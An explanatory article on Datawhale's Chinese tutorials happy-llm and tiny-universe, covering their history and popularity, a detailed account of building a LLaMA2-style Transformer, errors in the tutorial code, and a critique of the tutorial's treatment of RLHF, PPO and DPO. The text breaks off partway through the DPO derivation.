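# Datawhale's happy-llm and tiny-universe: tutorials on building a language model from scratch

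## What are happy-llm and tiny-universe, and how widely are they used?

happy-llm and tiny-universe are free tutorials, in Chinese, that teach how large language models work by having the reader write and train small ones. Their publisher, Datawhale, is an open-source community for learning about AI that dates from 2018 and gives its core value as "for the learner". By July 2026 it had 216 repositories (project folders) on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. They include pumpkin-book, which explains the formulas in a Chinese machine-learning textbook, and llm-cookbook, a Chinese version of Andrew Ng's courses on language models.

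A language model is a program that predicts text from the text around it, usually what comes next. It processes text as tokens, each of which is a character, a word or part of a word. happy-llm gives the example of "unhappiness", which splits into "un", "happi" and "ness", so that a model can infer the word's meaning from the pieces even if the whole word wasn't in its training data. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. A model that has had only this stage is called a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on example instructions and replies, so that it answers requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to give replies that people prefer.

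### From using models to building them

Datawhale's earlier tutorials on language models taught people how to use them. According to the preface of Datawhale's *Happy-LLM* (version 1.0), the community created two in late 2023: self-llm, on how to install, run and fine-tune open models, and llm-universe, on how to build an application around a model. ecosyste.ms' *llm-universe* dates the llm-universe repository to 29 October 2023. Both courses start from a model that someone else has trained.

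tiny-universe followed in 2024 or thereabouts, with a different idea. Its Chinese title means roughly "a white-box guide to building large models", a white box being a system whose insides are open to view, and the reader writes the parts in simplified code. The exact starting date is hard to pin down. SourcePulse's *tiny-universe*, a project profile from August 2025, gives the repository's age as one year. At least one part is older than that. Song Zhixue (宋志学, 2024), in *动手做一个最小Agent* ("Build a minimal agent by hand"), published the agent module on 16 April 2024 and linked to a repository under Song's own account. The retrieval module and the small language model have repositories there too. So tiny-universe looks, at least in part, like one person's exercises that grew into a group project. Xiao Hongru, Song and Zou Yuheng lead it.

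happy-llm came out as a PDF a year or so later. The version 1.0 files of Datawhale's *Happy-LLM* (2025) carry the dates 9 and 10 June. In the preface Datawhale explains that learners' feedback on the two 2023 courses had exposed a gap: there was no complete tutorial that taught the principles from zero and also took the reader through building and training a model. The preface does not mention tiny-universe, which by then covered a good deal of this ground. The likely reason is the word "complete". tiny-universe is a set of separate exercises for people who already know deep learning, whereas happy-llm is a book, with an order to it and several chapters of theory before any model gets trained.

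Song and Zou, who worked on tiny-universe, also led the writing of happy-llm, with Zhu Xinzhong as expert adviser. Song was studying geographic information systems when the agent article appeared, and mentioned plans to add tools for that field. Both tutorials use the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Anyone may copy and adapt them for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and release adaptations under the same terms.

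Datawhale wrote happy-llm for university students, researchers and enthusiasts. It expects readers to have some programming experience, especially in Python, and recommends knowing the basics of deep learning and the vocabulary of natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to process human language. That is fairly demanding for a course that starts "from scratch", a phrase that refers more to how the model is built than to what readers already know.

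### What happy-llm covers

The book has seven chapters. The first four are theory and the last three are practice, though some of the theory comes with code.

1. **Basic concepts of NLP.** The history of the field, its standard tasks, and the ways researchers have turned text into numbers.
2. **The Transformer.** The neural network design behind nearly all large language models, and attention, the operation by which each token takes in information from other tokens.
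3. **Pretrained language models.** The three families of Transformer (encoder-only, encoder-decoder and decoder-only), with well-known examples.
4. **Large language models.** What sets them apart from earlier pretrained models, and the stages of training, RLHF included.
5. **Building a large model.** The reader writes a model on the design of Meta's LLaMA2, trains a tokenizer (the program that turns text into numbered tokens and back), then pretrains and fine-tunes the model.
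6. **Training in practice.** The same work with Transformers, a standard software library, plus LoRA and QLoRA, which make fine-tuning cheaper.
7. **Applications.** Evaluation, retrieval and agents.

Chapter 1 surveys the field for readers from outside it. It introduces nine tasks, most with a small worked example. Chinese word segmentation comes first, because Chinese is written without spaces between words and a program has to find the boundaries before it can do much else. The chapter then follows text representation from word counts to n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it. Next is Word2Vec (2013), which gives each word a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. The chapter ends with ELMo, which gives a word different numbers depending on the sentence around it.

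This long approach reflects the preface's view of large language models as an outgrowth of earlier pretrained models, with many more parameters, far more training text, and two added stages of training (instruction tuning and RLHF). Readers who accept that view have good reason to study the earlier models first, but those who only want to build something can go to chapter 5, and Datawhale invites readers to choose chapters by interest.

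The book has changed since version 1.0. A later English introduction to Datawhale's *Happy-LLM* still marks chapter 6 as under construction and links to downloads of two finished 215-million-parameter models, one only pretrained and the other also fine-tuned. A separate release adds a 936-megabyte bundle of slides.

### tiny-universe, module by module

SourcePulse lists seven modules in tiny-universe. Three cover the language model itself: TinyTransformer, TinyLLM (which trains a small model) and Qwen-Blog (a walkthrough of the Qwen model family). The other four are TinyRAG, TinyAgent, TinyEval and TinyDiffusion.

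**TinyRAG** does retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): it looks up passages in a collection of documents and puts them into the model's prompt, so that the model can answer from them instead of from memory. SourcePulse's *TinyRAG* divides the work into indexing, retrieval and generation. The code in Sohu Tech Products' *Build a Minimal Retrieval‑Augmented Generation (Tiny‑RAG) from Scratch*, whose class names match tiny-universe's, makes the steps concrete. The program cuts each document into pieces of up to 600 tokens, and begins each new piece with the last 150 characters of the one before, so that text at a boundary keeps some context. An embedding model turns every piece into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When a question arrives, the program turns that into a vector q as well and compares it with the vector d of every stored piece by cosine similarity:

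similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The program gives the closest piece to the language model and instructs it to summarise the passage, answer from it, and indicate if the answer is missing. By default the program retrieves only one piece, so if the answer is split between two distant places, the response will include only half of it unless the reader raises the number of pieces retrieved.

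**TinyAgent** gives a language model a tool, Google search. Song uses the open model InternLM2 and a prompt format from ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The prompt describes the tool and has the model write a thought, then an action, then the input for that action. Ordinary code reads the model's output, runs the search and adds the result to the text. A question that needs the tool therefore takes two calls to the model. In the first, the model picks the tool and the search terms. In the second, it answers the question using the search result.

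Song's sample run also shows that the prompt controls the model only loosely. The user typed only a greeting, but the model searched Google for "hello" (in Chinese), received example sentences from a dictionary site, and then greeted the user back. The run used the 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, which Song recommends as steadier than the 7-billion one.

**TinyEval** scores a model's answers against reference answers. tkgaolol, in *Tiny-Universe Study Notes*, describes two stages, first collecting the answers and then scoring them, with a choice of metrics. One of these is F1, which measures how many words the two answers share. Precision P is the share of the model's words that also appear in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, and

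F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A learner worked through several cases in *【Datawhale-tinyuniverse】TinyEval学习*. One question has the reference answer "100,000 yuan", which is two words in Chinese once the program has removed the punctuation. The model replied with an eight-word sentence saying that the boiler company had paid an advance of 100,000 yuan. Precision is therefore 2/8 and recall 2/2, which gives an F1 of only 0.4 even though the reply was correct. (The learner's printout also gives recall as 0.25, because the print command repeats the precision, but the final score is right.) The prompt had asked for only the answer, so the low score partly reflects a failure to follow instructions, though the score alone doesn't show this. Over 66 questions the model, GLM-3-turbo from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 61.1 out of 100, and the learner concluded that the metric did not capture its real ability.

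**TinyDiffusion** generates images. Its folder in the deployment guide *Tiny-Universe部署实战* is named "ddpm", which suggests a denoising diffusion probabilistic model, a standard design. Keras' *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Model* explains that training gradually adds random noise to images on a fixed schedule, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses those predictions to remove it step by step.

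SourcePulse calls the method of the whole project "purely hand-crafted", but the retrieval, agent and evaluation modules use ready-made models. TinyRAG can get its vectors from OpenAI or Zhipu over the internet, TinyAgent loads InternLM2 through a standard library, and the TinyEval learner rented GLM-3-turbo from Zhipu. The reader writes the code around the model by hand, without frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which would hide the steps. That code is most of what there is to understand in an agent or a retrieval system.

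### How many people use them

The most visible measure of use is GitHub stars. A star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add to a repository in one click.

| Tutorial | Earlier count | Later count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| happy-llm | 2,200 (version 1.0, June 2025) | 32,000 (July 2026) |
| tiny-universe | 3,420 (August 2025) | 4,800 (May 2026) |
| self-llm | | 31,200 (July 2026) |
| hello-agents | | 65,500 (July 2026) |
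| LLMs-from-scratch | 61,000 (August 2025) | 100,000 (August 2026) |

hello-agents is Datawhale's course on building AI agents. LLMs-from-scratch is the code for a book by the American-based researcher Sebastian Raschka and the closest English counterpart to happy-llm; Raschka, in *LLMs From Scratch Reaches 100,000 GitHub Stars*, announced the round number. happy-llm gained about 2,300 stars a month over its first year, against roughly 3,200 for Raschka's repository over a similar period. For a tutorial in Chinese that had only just come out, this is a lot. tiny-universe gained about 150 a month.

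Datawhale's hello-agents has twice as many stars as happy-llm, which probably means more people want to build with models than want to build models. But the evidence is mixed, because self-llm, which is also about using models, has about as many stars as happy-llm despite a head start of a year and a half. Not every Datawhale course draws a large audience either. Its hello-gpu, on programming AMD's graphics chips, had 25 stars in July 2026, though it may be new.

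Activity on the two tutorials has slowed. *datawhalechina repositories* lists happy-llm as last changed on 6 May 2026, when it had 30,699 stars. beam's *datawhalechina/tiny-universe*, from the same month, counts 14 contributors to tiny-universe, finds no change in the previous three months and labels the project "dying". The label seems harsh for a tutorial, which, unlike a working tool, can be finished. But the libraries it depends on keep changing, and code that nobody updates will eventually stop running on a new reader's machine.

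Stars are decent evidence that a repository has drawn attention but poor evidence that people have studied it, since users can star it without reading it and readers who finish the tutorial may never star it. The happy-llm introduction also includes a request for a star from anyone it has helped, and Song's agent article ends with the same request. Forking a repository, which makes a personal copy of it, takes slightly more intent, and happy-llm's forks rose from 158 to about 3,000 over the same thirteen months. Raschka's *Book companion hub* shows Amazon ratings as well as stars: 504 ratings of the book, averaging 4.5 out of 5, and 99,300 stars for the code, or about one rating for every 200 stars. Most users of the free code have presumably never bought the book on Amazon, so the ratio is only a rough indication of how much less effort it takes to star a repository than to rate a book.

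Datawhale stamps its logo across the happy-llm PDF to stop marketing accounts from adding their own watermarks and selling the free book to beginners, according to the release notes. Such resale would be another sign of demand, but the notes include no figure for how many copies have been sold.

Learners' notes come closer than star counts to showing actual use. *Reading Happy-LLM Notes* (2025) retells the preface in English, and *Happy LLM* summarizes the book chapter by chapter. For tiny-universe, Datawhale has run study groups whose members complete set tasks and post what they did. tkgaolol's repository covers four tasks: the Qwen walkthrough, pretraining a small model, the agent and the evaluation module. In *DWC-尝试一个小agent*, a learner warns that the agent exercise needs a way around China's internet restrictions, because its only tool is Google search. Another, in *从零预训练一个tiny-llama#Datawhale组队学习Task2*,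 set aside about a day for a training run, got mostly ungrammatical stories out of it, and guessed that the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, had been too high.

These posts are good evidence that some people did the exercises and could explain them afterwards. They come from readers who got far enough to post, so we can't tell much from them about how many gave up. Somebody would have to test a whole group before and after the course, including those who dropped out, to find out what a typical reader gains.

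## How do the tutorials teach a reader to build a Transformer?

happy-llm has the reader build a Transformer twice: the original 2017 design in chapter 2, then the LLaMA2-style model in chapter 5. tiny-universe instead walks the reader through the source code of Qwen2, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Attention is the hardest part of either route, and happy-llm derives it from something any programmer knows.

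### Attention as a loose dictionary lookup

Datawhale starts with a small Python dictionary in which "apple" has the value 10, "banana" 5 and "chair" 2. An ordinary lookup needs an exact match, so a search for "fruit" finds nothing. Attention allows partial matches. If apple gets a weight of 0.6, banana 0.4 and chair 0, the result is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 8

The search term is the query, the dictionary's entries are the keys, and the numbers stored under them are the values. In a language model all of these are vectors, and the program has to calculate the weights.

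It does so with dot products: multiply two vectors element by element and add up the results. Related words tend to have similar vectors, as in Word2Vec, and so a large dot product. If K is a matrix with one key per row, then qKᵀ gives the query q a score for every key. A function called softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Suppose that apple, banana and chair score 3.4, 3.0 and −2. Their weights are then about 0.597, 0.400 and 0.003, and the lookup returns 7.98. The chair's weight was exactly zero in the example with hand-picked weights, but it can't be zero here because the exponential of an ordinary number is always positive.

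Stacking many queries into a matrix Q, and the values into a matrix V, gives the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here d_k is the length of each query and key vector. Datawhale's one-sentence explanation for dividing by √d_k is that when d_k is large, softmax exaggerates the differences between scores, and the gradients (which determine how training changes each parameter) become unstable. If the elements of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. In the chapter 5 model d_k is 48, so scores typically differ by about √48, or 6.9, and softmax gives two such scores weights in a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. Nearly all the weight then goes to one token, and small changes in the scores hardly affect the result, so the gradients are close to zero. After the division, a typical difference is about 1 and the ratio is 2.7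 to 1.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. The program multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce its query, key and value, so training determines which tokens match and what information passes between them.

### Masks and heads

Datawhale shows next-token prediction with the sentence "I like you". Given a start marker, the model should predict "I"; given the marker and "I", it should predict "like", and so on. Doing these steps one at a time would waste the Transformer's main advantage over earlier recurrent networks, its ability to process a whole sequence at once. But if the model sees the whole sentence, it can copy the next word instead of predicting it.

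A mask solves this. For four tokens it looks like this:

```
0   −∞   −∞   −∞
0    0   −∞   −∞
0    0    0   −∞
0    0    0    0
```

The program adds the mask to the matrix of scores before it applies softmax. The exponential of −∞ is 0, so later tokens get a weight of zero and the remaining weights still add up to 1. The third row now depends only on the first three tokens, and the fourth row depends on all four. Each row is a separate prediction exercise, and the model does all of them in one pass. Datawhale illustrates the idea with five copies of the sentence, each with one more word uncovered. This could mislead a beginner, because the code feeds in the sentence once and hides entries in the score matrix. Generation is still sequential because the model needs each new token before it can predict the next.

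A single attention calculation gives each token only one set of weights, but a verb, for example, relates differently to its subject and its object. The Transformer therefore runs several calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The program joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, W_O. With a width of 768 and 16 heads, each head works on vectors of 48 numbers, so the 16 together need about as much computation as one head of full width. Datawhale's code stores the heads' matrices side by side in one large matrix, does a single multiplication and then splits the result.

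The three families of model in chapter 3 also differ in where they use the mask. Encoder-only models such as Google's BERT let every token draw on both sides of the text, and learn by filling in hidden words, which suits tasks like classification. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 read the input without the mask and write the output with it. Decoder-only models such as GPT use it throughout and only predict the next token, so any text can serve as training data and the training task is the same as the eventual use. Datawhale notes that nearly all large language models are now decoder-only. It also covers Zhipu's GLM, which combined filling in hidden words with next-token prediction by hiding runs of tokens and predicting each run in order. Zhipu went back to plain next-token prediction with ChatGLM2.

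### Assembling the LLaMA2-style model

The chapter 5 model has 12 layers, a width of 768, a vocabulary of 6,144 tokens and a maximum input of 512 tokens. (Datawhale's downloadable models are larger.) An embedding table turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, which then passes through the layers. Each layer does two things to its input x:

h = x + Attention(RMSNorm(x))

y = h + FeedForward(RMSNorm(h))

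The additions are residual connections. Each layer adds its output to its input, so information and gradients have a direct path through all 12 layers.

RMSNorm keeps the size of the vectors under control. It divides each vector by the root mean square of its n elements and then multiplies each element by a learned factor wᵢ:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = wᵢ xᵢ / √((1/n) Σⱼ xⱼ² + ε)

The small constant ε, here 0.00001, prevents division by zero. The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so with all the factors at 1 it becomes about (0.85, 1.13). Chapter 5 describes this as keeping the scale of the weights in check, both in version 1.0 and in the later English edition, Datawhale's *Building a Large Language Model Hands-On*. This is a mistake, because the function rescales the vectors passing through the model, not the weights.

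Position needs separate treatment, because the attention formula takes no account of word order. Datawhale's example is that "I like you" and "you like me" consist of the same three tokens in Chinese. The original Transformer adds a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector. LLaMA2 uses rotary position embeddings, which treat each query and key as a series of number pairs and rotate every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position m:

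a′ = a cos(mθⱼ) − b sin(mθⱼ)

b′ = a sin(mθⱼ) + b cos(mθⱼ)

where θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d), d is the head width of 48, and j runs from 0 to 23. The first pair turns by one radian per token. The last turns by about 0.00015, so it has barely moved after 512 tokens. If a query at position m rotates by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, the angle between them changes by (n − m)θ. The score therefore depends on how far apart the tokens are, wherever they stand in the text. None of this needs any parameters.

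Chapter 5 gives the code for the rotation but hardly any of this reasoning. Datawhale writes only that rotary embeddings give attention "stronger contextual information". Chapter 2 uses complex numbers to derive the older sine-and-cosine scheme, but readers have to connect that derivation to rotary embeddings themselves.

The attention module uses grouped-query attention, which Meta adopted for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2. It has 16 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so each key-value head serves two query heads. This design is mainly meant to save memory during generation, when a program normally caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Halving the key-value heads halves that cache. But the tutorial's generation function has no cache and recomputes everything for each new token. The code also copies the 8 key-value heads back up to 16 before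 calculating the scores. The reader's model therefore gains only smaller key and value matrices, which saves about 7 million parameters.

After attention comes the feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately:

FeedForward(x) = W₂(SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. SiLU(W₁x) acts as a gate on W₃x, so little of W₃x gets through where SiLU(W₁x) is close to zero. The code sets the inner width to four times 768, takes two thirds of that and rounds up to a multiple of 64, which gives 2,048. Datawhale doesn't explain the two thirds, which offsets the gated layer's extra matrix. With three matrices and an inner width of 2,048, the gated layer has exactly as many parameters as an ordinary feed-forward layer with two matrices and an inner width of 3,072.

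After the last layer and a final RMSNorm, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. It does this with the embedding table again, taking the dot product of the final vector with each token's row. Sharing the table between input and output saves another 4.7 million parameters. The whole count is then easy to do by hand:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
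| Attention: query and output matrices | 2 × 768 × 768 | 1,179,648 |
| Attention: key and value matrices | 2 × 768 × 384 | 589,824 |
| Feed-forward layer | 3 × 768 × 2,048 | 4,718,592 |
| Two norms | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| **One layer** | | **6,489,600** |
| Twelve layers | 12 × 6,489,600 | 77,875,200 |
| Embedding table, shared with the output | 6,144 × 768 | 4,718,592 |
| Final norm | 768 | 768 |
| **Total** | | **82,594,560** |

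The total is exactly the number that the tutorial's code prints. Attention comes to 1,769,472 parameters per layer, and the feed-forward layers hold more than two thirds of the model, although the book spends far more pages on attention. (The embedding table and a feed-forward layer have the same count by coincidence.)

### What the tests catch

After each part, Datawhale has the reader feed in random numbers and check the shape of the output. An input of 50 tokens with 768 numbers each should come out the same size. If it does, Datawhale tells the reader that the module is correct, which overstates what the test shows. A shape test catches a matrix of the wrong size and many wrongly ordered dimensions, which are probably a beginner's most common mistakes. But an attention module with no mask would pass, and so would an RMSNorm that returned its input unchanged. The parameter count is a better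 check. For example, if the input and output layers failed to share their embedding table, the count would be too high, at 87,313,152.

Several errors in the tutorial itself got past these tests. One is in the parameters' starting values. The code gives most matrices random values with a standard deviation of 0.02, but uses 0.02/√24, about 0.004, for what a comment calls the "residual projections", the matrices whose output is added back to the layer's input. In the feed-forward layer that matrix is W₂, but the code applies the smaller values to W₃. The harm is limited because the layer's output is proportional to both W₂ and W₃, so shrinking either one reduces the output by the same factor at the start of training, though the gradients differ. The mistake remains in Datawhale's later edition.

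Version 1.0 had a more serious error, which Datawhale has since corrected. Its model accepts inputs under the names that the Transformers library uses, but it uses the attention mask, a row of ones and zeros that separates real text from padding, as the list of correct answers. Training the model with those inputs would have taught it to predict token number 1 everywhere. The shape test never runs this code because it passes in only the tokens.

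The tests may not run the attention code the reader has written. If the installed version of PyTorch, the underlying software library, has its own fast attention function, the module calls that and skips the handwritten scores, mask and softmax. The configuration includes a switch for this, but it has no effect. To check the handwritten version, a reader has to force the program to use it, then change the last token of an input and see whether the outputs for earlier tokens stay the same.

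The chapter 2 code in version 1.0 has worse errors and doesn't run as printed. For instance, the attention module reads a setting that it never saved, and the decoder layer misspells the name of one of its norms. Python reports errors like these immediately, but two others produce no error message. The encoder layer normalizes its input before saving a copy for the residual connection, so the original vector is lost. The complete model also gives the same text to the encoder and the decoder. If a reader trained it to predict the next token, the decoder could read that token from the encoder's unmasked output. The chapter ends before any training, so this problem doesn't come up there.

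The tests also suggest that the chapter 5 code was first written for a smaller model. The chapter's model is 768 wide, but the RMSNorm test in version 1.0 prints a width of 288, and both editions test the rotary code on 6 heads of 48 numbers each, which also makes 288. The code probably came from llama2.c, a 2023 project in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained small LLaMA2-style models, because its 15-million-parameter model has the same width and number of heads.

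### Reading Qwen2 instead

tiny-universe's contributors take the opposite route in *Qwen整体介绍* ("A general introduction to Qwen"). They open the Qwen2 code in the Transformers library and work downwards, from the settings and the overall model to a single layer, and then to its attention, feed-forward and RMSNorm modules. At each level they cut the code back to its main path and comment on what remains. The structure is so close to LLaMA2's that the learner who wrote *从零预训练一个tiny-llama#Datawhale组队学习Task2* used the Qwen walkthrough to study the Llama design.

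The harder operations come with small experiments. For grouped-query attention, the reader creates random tensors (arrays of numbers) with 8 query heads and 2 key-value heads, expands the 2 key-value heads to 8, and tracks the shapes through the calculation. *Qwen整体介绍* also explains the purpose of grouped-query attention more clearly than happy-llm does, saying that a smaller cache leaves room on the graphics card to serve more users at once. It explains the mask row by row, showing that the first token's output uses only the first value vector, the second token's uses the first two, and so on.

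Reading production code shows the reader details that a teaching model can leave out. happy-llm's rotary code rotates neighbouring numbers together, whereas Qwen2 pairs each number in the first half of a head with its counterpart in the second half. Both arrangements work, but a model trained with one will produce nonsense under the other unless someone reorders its weights. A reader who tried to load published weights into handwritten code could spend days looking for the cause.

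The walkthrough in *Qwen整体介绍* wrongly describes the mask as optional after training, because the model then generates one token at a time and uses only the last position. Each new token needs no mask when a cache stores the earlier ones, but the prompt does because the model processes it all at once. Without a mask, the prompt's early tokens would take in information from later ones in the first layer, and the last position would then use those altered vectors in the second. The excerpts also omit parts of the original, so a reader can't run them as a model without going back to the library.

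Building a model from scratch, as happy-llm has readers do, teaches the design better than the Qwen2 walkthrough does. Someone who has written every file knows what each matrix is for and can account for all 82,594,560 parameters. The walkthrough is better preparation for working on other people's models, which usually means finding the right few lines in a large codebase. Beginners are probably better off starting with happy-llm, because the walkthrough offers little help to anyone who doesn't already know what a query or a residual connection is.

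Newer open models keep most of this 2023 design. The biggest change is in the feed-forward layer, which many of the large open models released since the start of 2025, including DeepSeek's and the larger Qwen3 models, replace with a mixture of experts. This is a set of dozens or hundreds of smaller feed-forward networks, of which each token uses only a few. Some models also compress the cached keys and values further than grouped-query attention does, or limit attention in most layers to nearby tokens so that long texts need less computation. Qwen3 also applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys.

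## What do the tutorials teach about RLHF, and is it right?

happy-llm has readers pretrain and fine-tune a model themselves, but it covers RLHF only in theory, in one section of chapter 4. The outline there is sound. Several details of the reinforcement learning step are wrong, though, and a reader who wrote code from them would get a program that doesn't train properly.

### What the tutorial means by alignment

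Datawhale divides the training of a language model into pretraining, which gives it knowledge, and alignment, which makes it agree with human values so that it produces what people want. SFT aligns the model with instructions. RLHF then aligns it with human values at a deeper level, to make it safe, useful and harmless. In Datawhale's analogy, the model is a student who learns basic knowledge in pretraining and how to solve problems in SFT, then does exercises in RLHF while people mark the answers. NiuTrans' *Alignment*, a chapter of another open textbook, also separates alignment with instructions from alignment with preferences.

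The main source here is Ouyang and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, though Datawhale calls the paper ChatGPT's technical report. The paper claims less about values than Datawhale does. It says explicitly that the method aligned the model with the preferences of the researchers and the approximately 40 contractors OpenAI hired to write and compare replies, not with human values in general. The paper's criteria were helpful, honest and harmless. Datawhale replaces "honest" with "safe", which adds little to "harmless".

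The two stages overlap more than chapter 4 suggests. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they compared replies for training, so RLHF also taught InstructGPT to follow instructions. People preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. SFT can teach values, too. In Datawhale's sample comparison, a user asks whether morning or evening is better for shoplifting. The preferred reply refuses in one sentence, and the rejected one discusses security cameras and how busy the staff are. Someone could have written that refusal as an SFT example. In practice, SFT needs a person to write a good reply, while RLHF only needs a person to pick the better of two.

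### The reward model

Datawhale introduces RLHF as learning from "real-time" human feedback, with annotators judging the model's replies as it produces them, which would be far too slow. In practice, people compare a batch of replies beforehand, and a reward model trained on their choices then scores the model's replies. Chapter 4 describes this a few paragraphs later. *Preference Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*, a draft of a later section, explains that automatic scoring avoids the cost and delay of keeping people involved.

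A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer produces one number instead of a score for every token in the vocabulary. It learns from comparisons rather than numerical scores because, as Datawhale explains, annotators have different values, and scoring would magnify their disagreements. Each ranking also produces many comparisons, since K ranked replies contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs. InstructGPT's contractors ranked 4 to 9 replies at a time, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons.

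For each pair, the program joins the prompt to the chosen reply and to the rejected one, and the reward model scores both. Datawhale describes the training as maximizing the difference between the two scores but gives no formula. The standard loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the chosen reply scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the chosen reply is σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.313. If the chosen reply scored 5 points higher than the rejected one, the loss would be only 0.007. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model ranks wrongly, whereas maximizing the difference itself would push every pair apart without limit. A score is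 meaningful only relative to other scores, because adding 100 to both would leave the probability and the loss unchanged.

Datawhale correctly reports that OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter language model. But it also leaves open whether a reward model should start from a fine-tuned language model or be trained from scratch on the comparisons. Developers almost always start from a trained model. OpenAI had comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, which is far too little text for a network to learn language from.

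### PPO and its four models

In the second step, PPO trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The program needs four models at once, and Datawhale describes correctly where each comes from:

| Model | Starts as a copy of | Changes in training? | Job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | the SFT model | yes | writes the replies |
| Reference | the SFT model | no | shows how far the actor has moved from the SFT model |
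| Reward | the trained reward model | no | scores each finished reply |
| Critic | the trained reward model | yes | predicts, at each token, the reward still to come |

Datawhale says the reference and reward models are both frozen to stop the actor from drifting so far that it loses what it learned in pretraining and SFT. That is true of the reference model, but the reward model is frozen because it defines the goal, and a goal that changed during training would be hard to learn. The critic predicts how well the actor will do, so it has to be updated as the actor changes.

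Even the frozen reference model doesn't fully protect the earlier abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT got worse at some standard language tests. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO stage reduced this decline more than a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model did. Chapter 4 doesn't mention this method.

Datawhale estimates that RLHF with 7-billion-parameter models needs about 240 GB of memory, spread over four 80 GB graphics cards, and describes this as the memory for loading the models. But loading four such models takes only 56 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. A model in training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the program uses to update it. At that rate, the actor and critic take 112 GB each. The two frozen models take 14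 GB each, so the total is 252 GB, close to Datawhale's figure. Storing every number in 2 bytes, without the extra copy of the weights, would reduce the total to 140 GB. Neither total includes the intermediate results of the calculation.

The most serious mistake concerns the reference model. In Datawhale's account, the actor and the reference model each write a reply to the prompt, and the program measures the difference between the two replies. In standard RLHF the reference model writes nothing. The actor writes a reply, and the program checks how probable each of its tokens was under both models. WalkingLabs' *PPO-RLHF* gives the reward for token y_t as

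r_t = −β [log π(y_t) − log π_ref(y_t)]

and adds the reward model's score at the last token. Here π and π_ref are the probabilities under the actor and the reference model, given the prompt and the reply so far, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the actor gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.25, then with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × log 2, or 0.069. Added up over a reply and averaged over many replies, the log ratios give the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula for a whole reply in RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* is accordingly the reward model's score minus a weighted KL divergence.

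Two separately written replies can't provide this number, because once they differ by a word, the models are predicting continuations of different text and their probabilities at each position are no longer comparable. The mistake also adds time, since a model needs 500 sequential steps to write a 500-token reply but can check 500 existing tokens in one pass.

Datawhale also confuses the reward with the advantage, which measures how much better a token turned out than the critic expected. In its simplest form the advantage is

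A_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

where V_t is the critic's prediction before token t, V_{t+1} is its prediction afterwards, and γ is a weight on the future, often set to 1 for language models. Suppose that the critic's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when the actor writes the token in the example above. The advantage is −0.069 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.131, so PPO makes the token more likely. (Most programs also take account of later steps.) Datawhale instead puts the KL divergence, the reward model's score and the critic's output into a single "reward function", and uses A_t for the reward model's score. It also describes γ as the weight on the next time step, "that is, sample". The next step is the next token of the same reply. If it were the next sample, the training signal for one reply would depend on whichever unrelated prompt happened to come after it.

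Datawhale then refers readers elsewhere for how the actor and critic update their parameters. This leaves out clipping, the feature that sets PPO apart from simpler methods. PPO maximizes

min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)

where ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the actor wrote the reply, and clip keeps that ratio within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage can go from a probability of 0.50 to 0.60, and the program gains nothing by raising it further on the same batch of replies. This makes it less likely that one lucky reply will change the model too much.

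### DPO, the cheaper substitute

Datawhale recommends DPO to readers without the resources to run PPO. It accurately describes the method as supervised learning with two language models and no separate reward model, but leaves the formula and the proof to the original paper, Rafailov and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

The proof starts from the same goal as PPO, a high reward with a KL penalty of weight β. For any reward r, the best possible model is already known:

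π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

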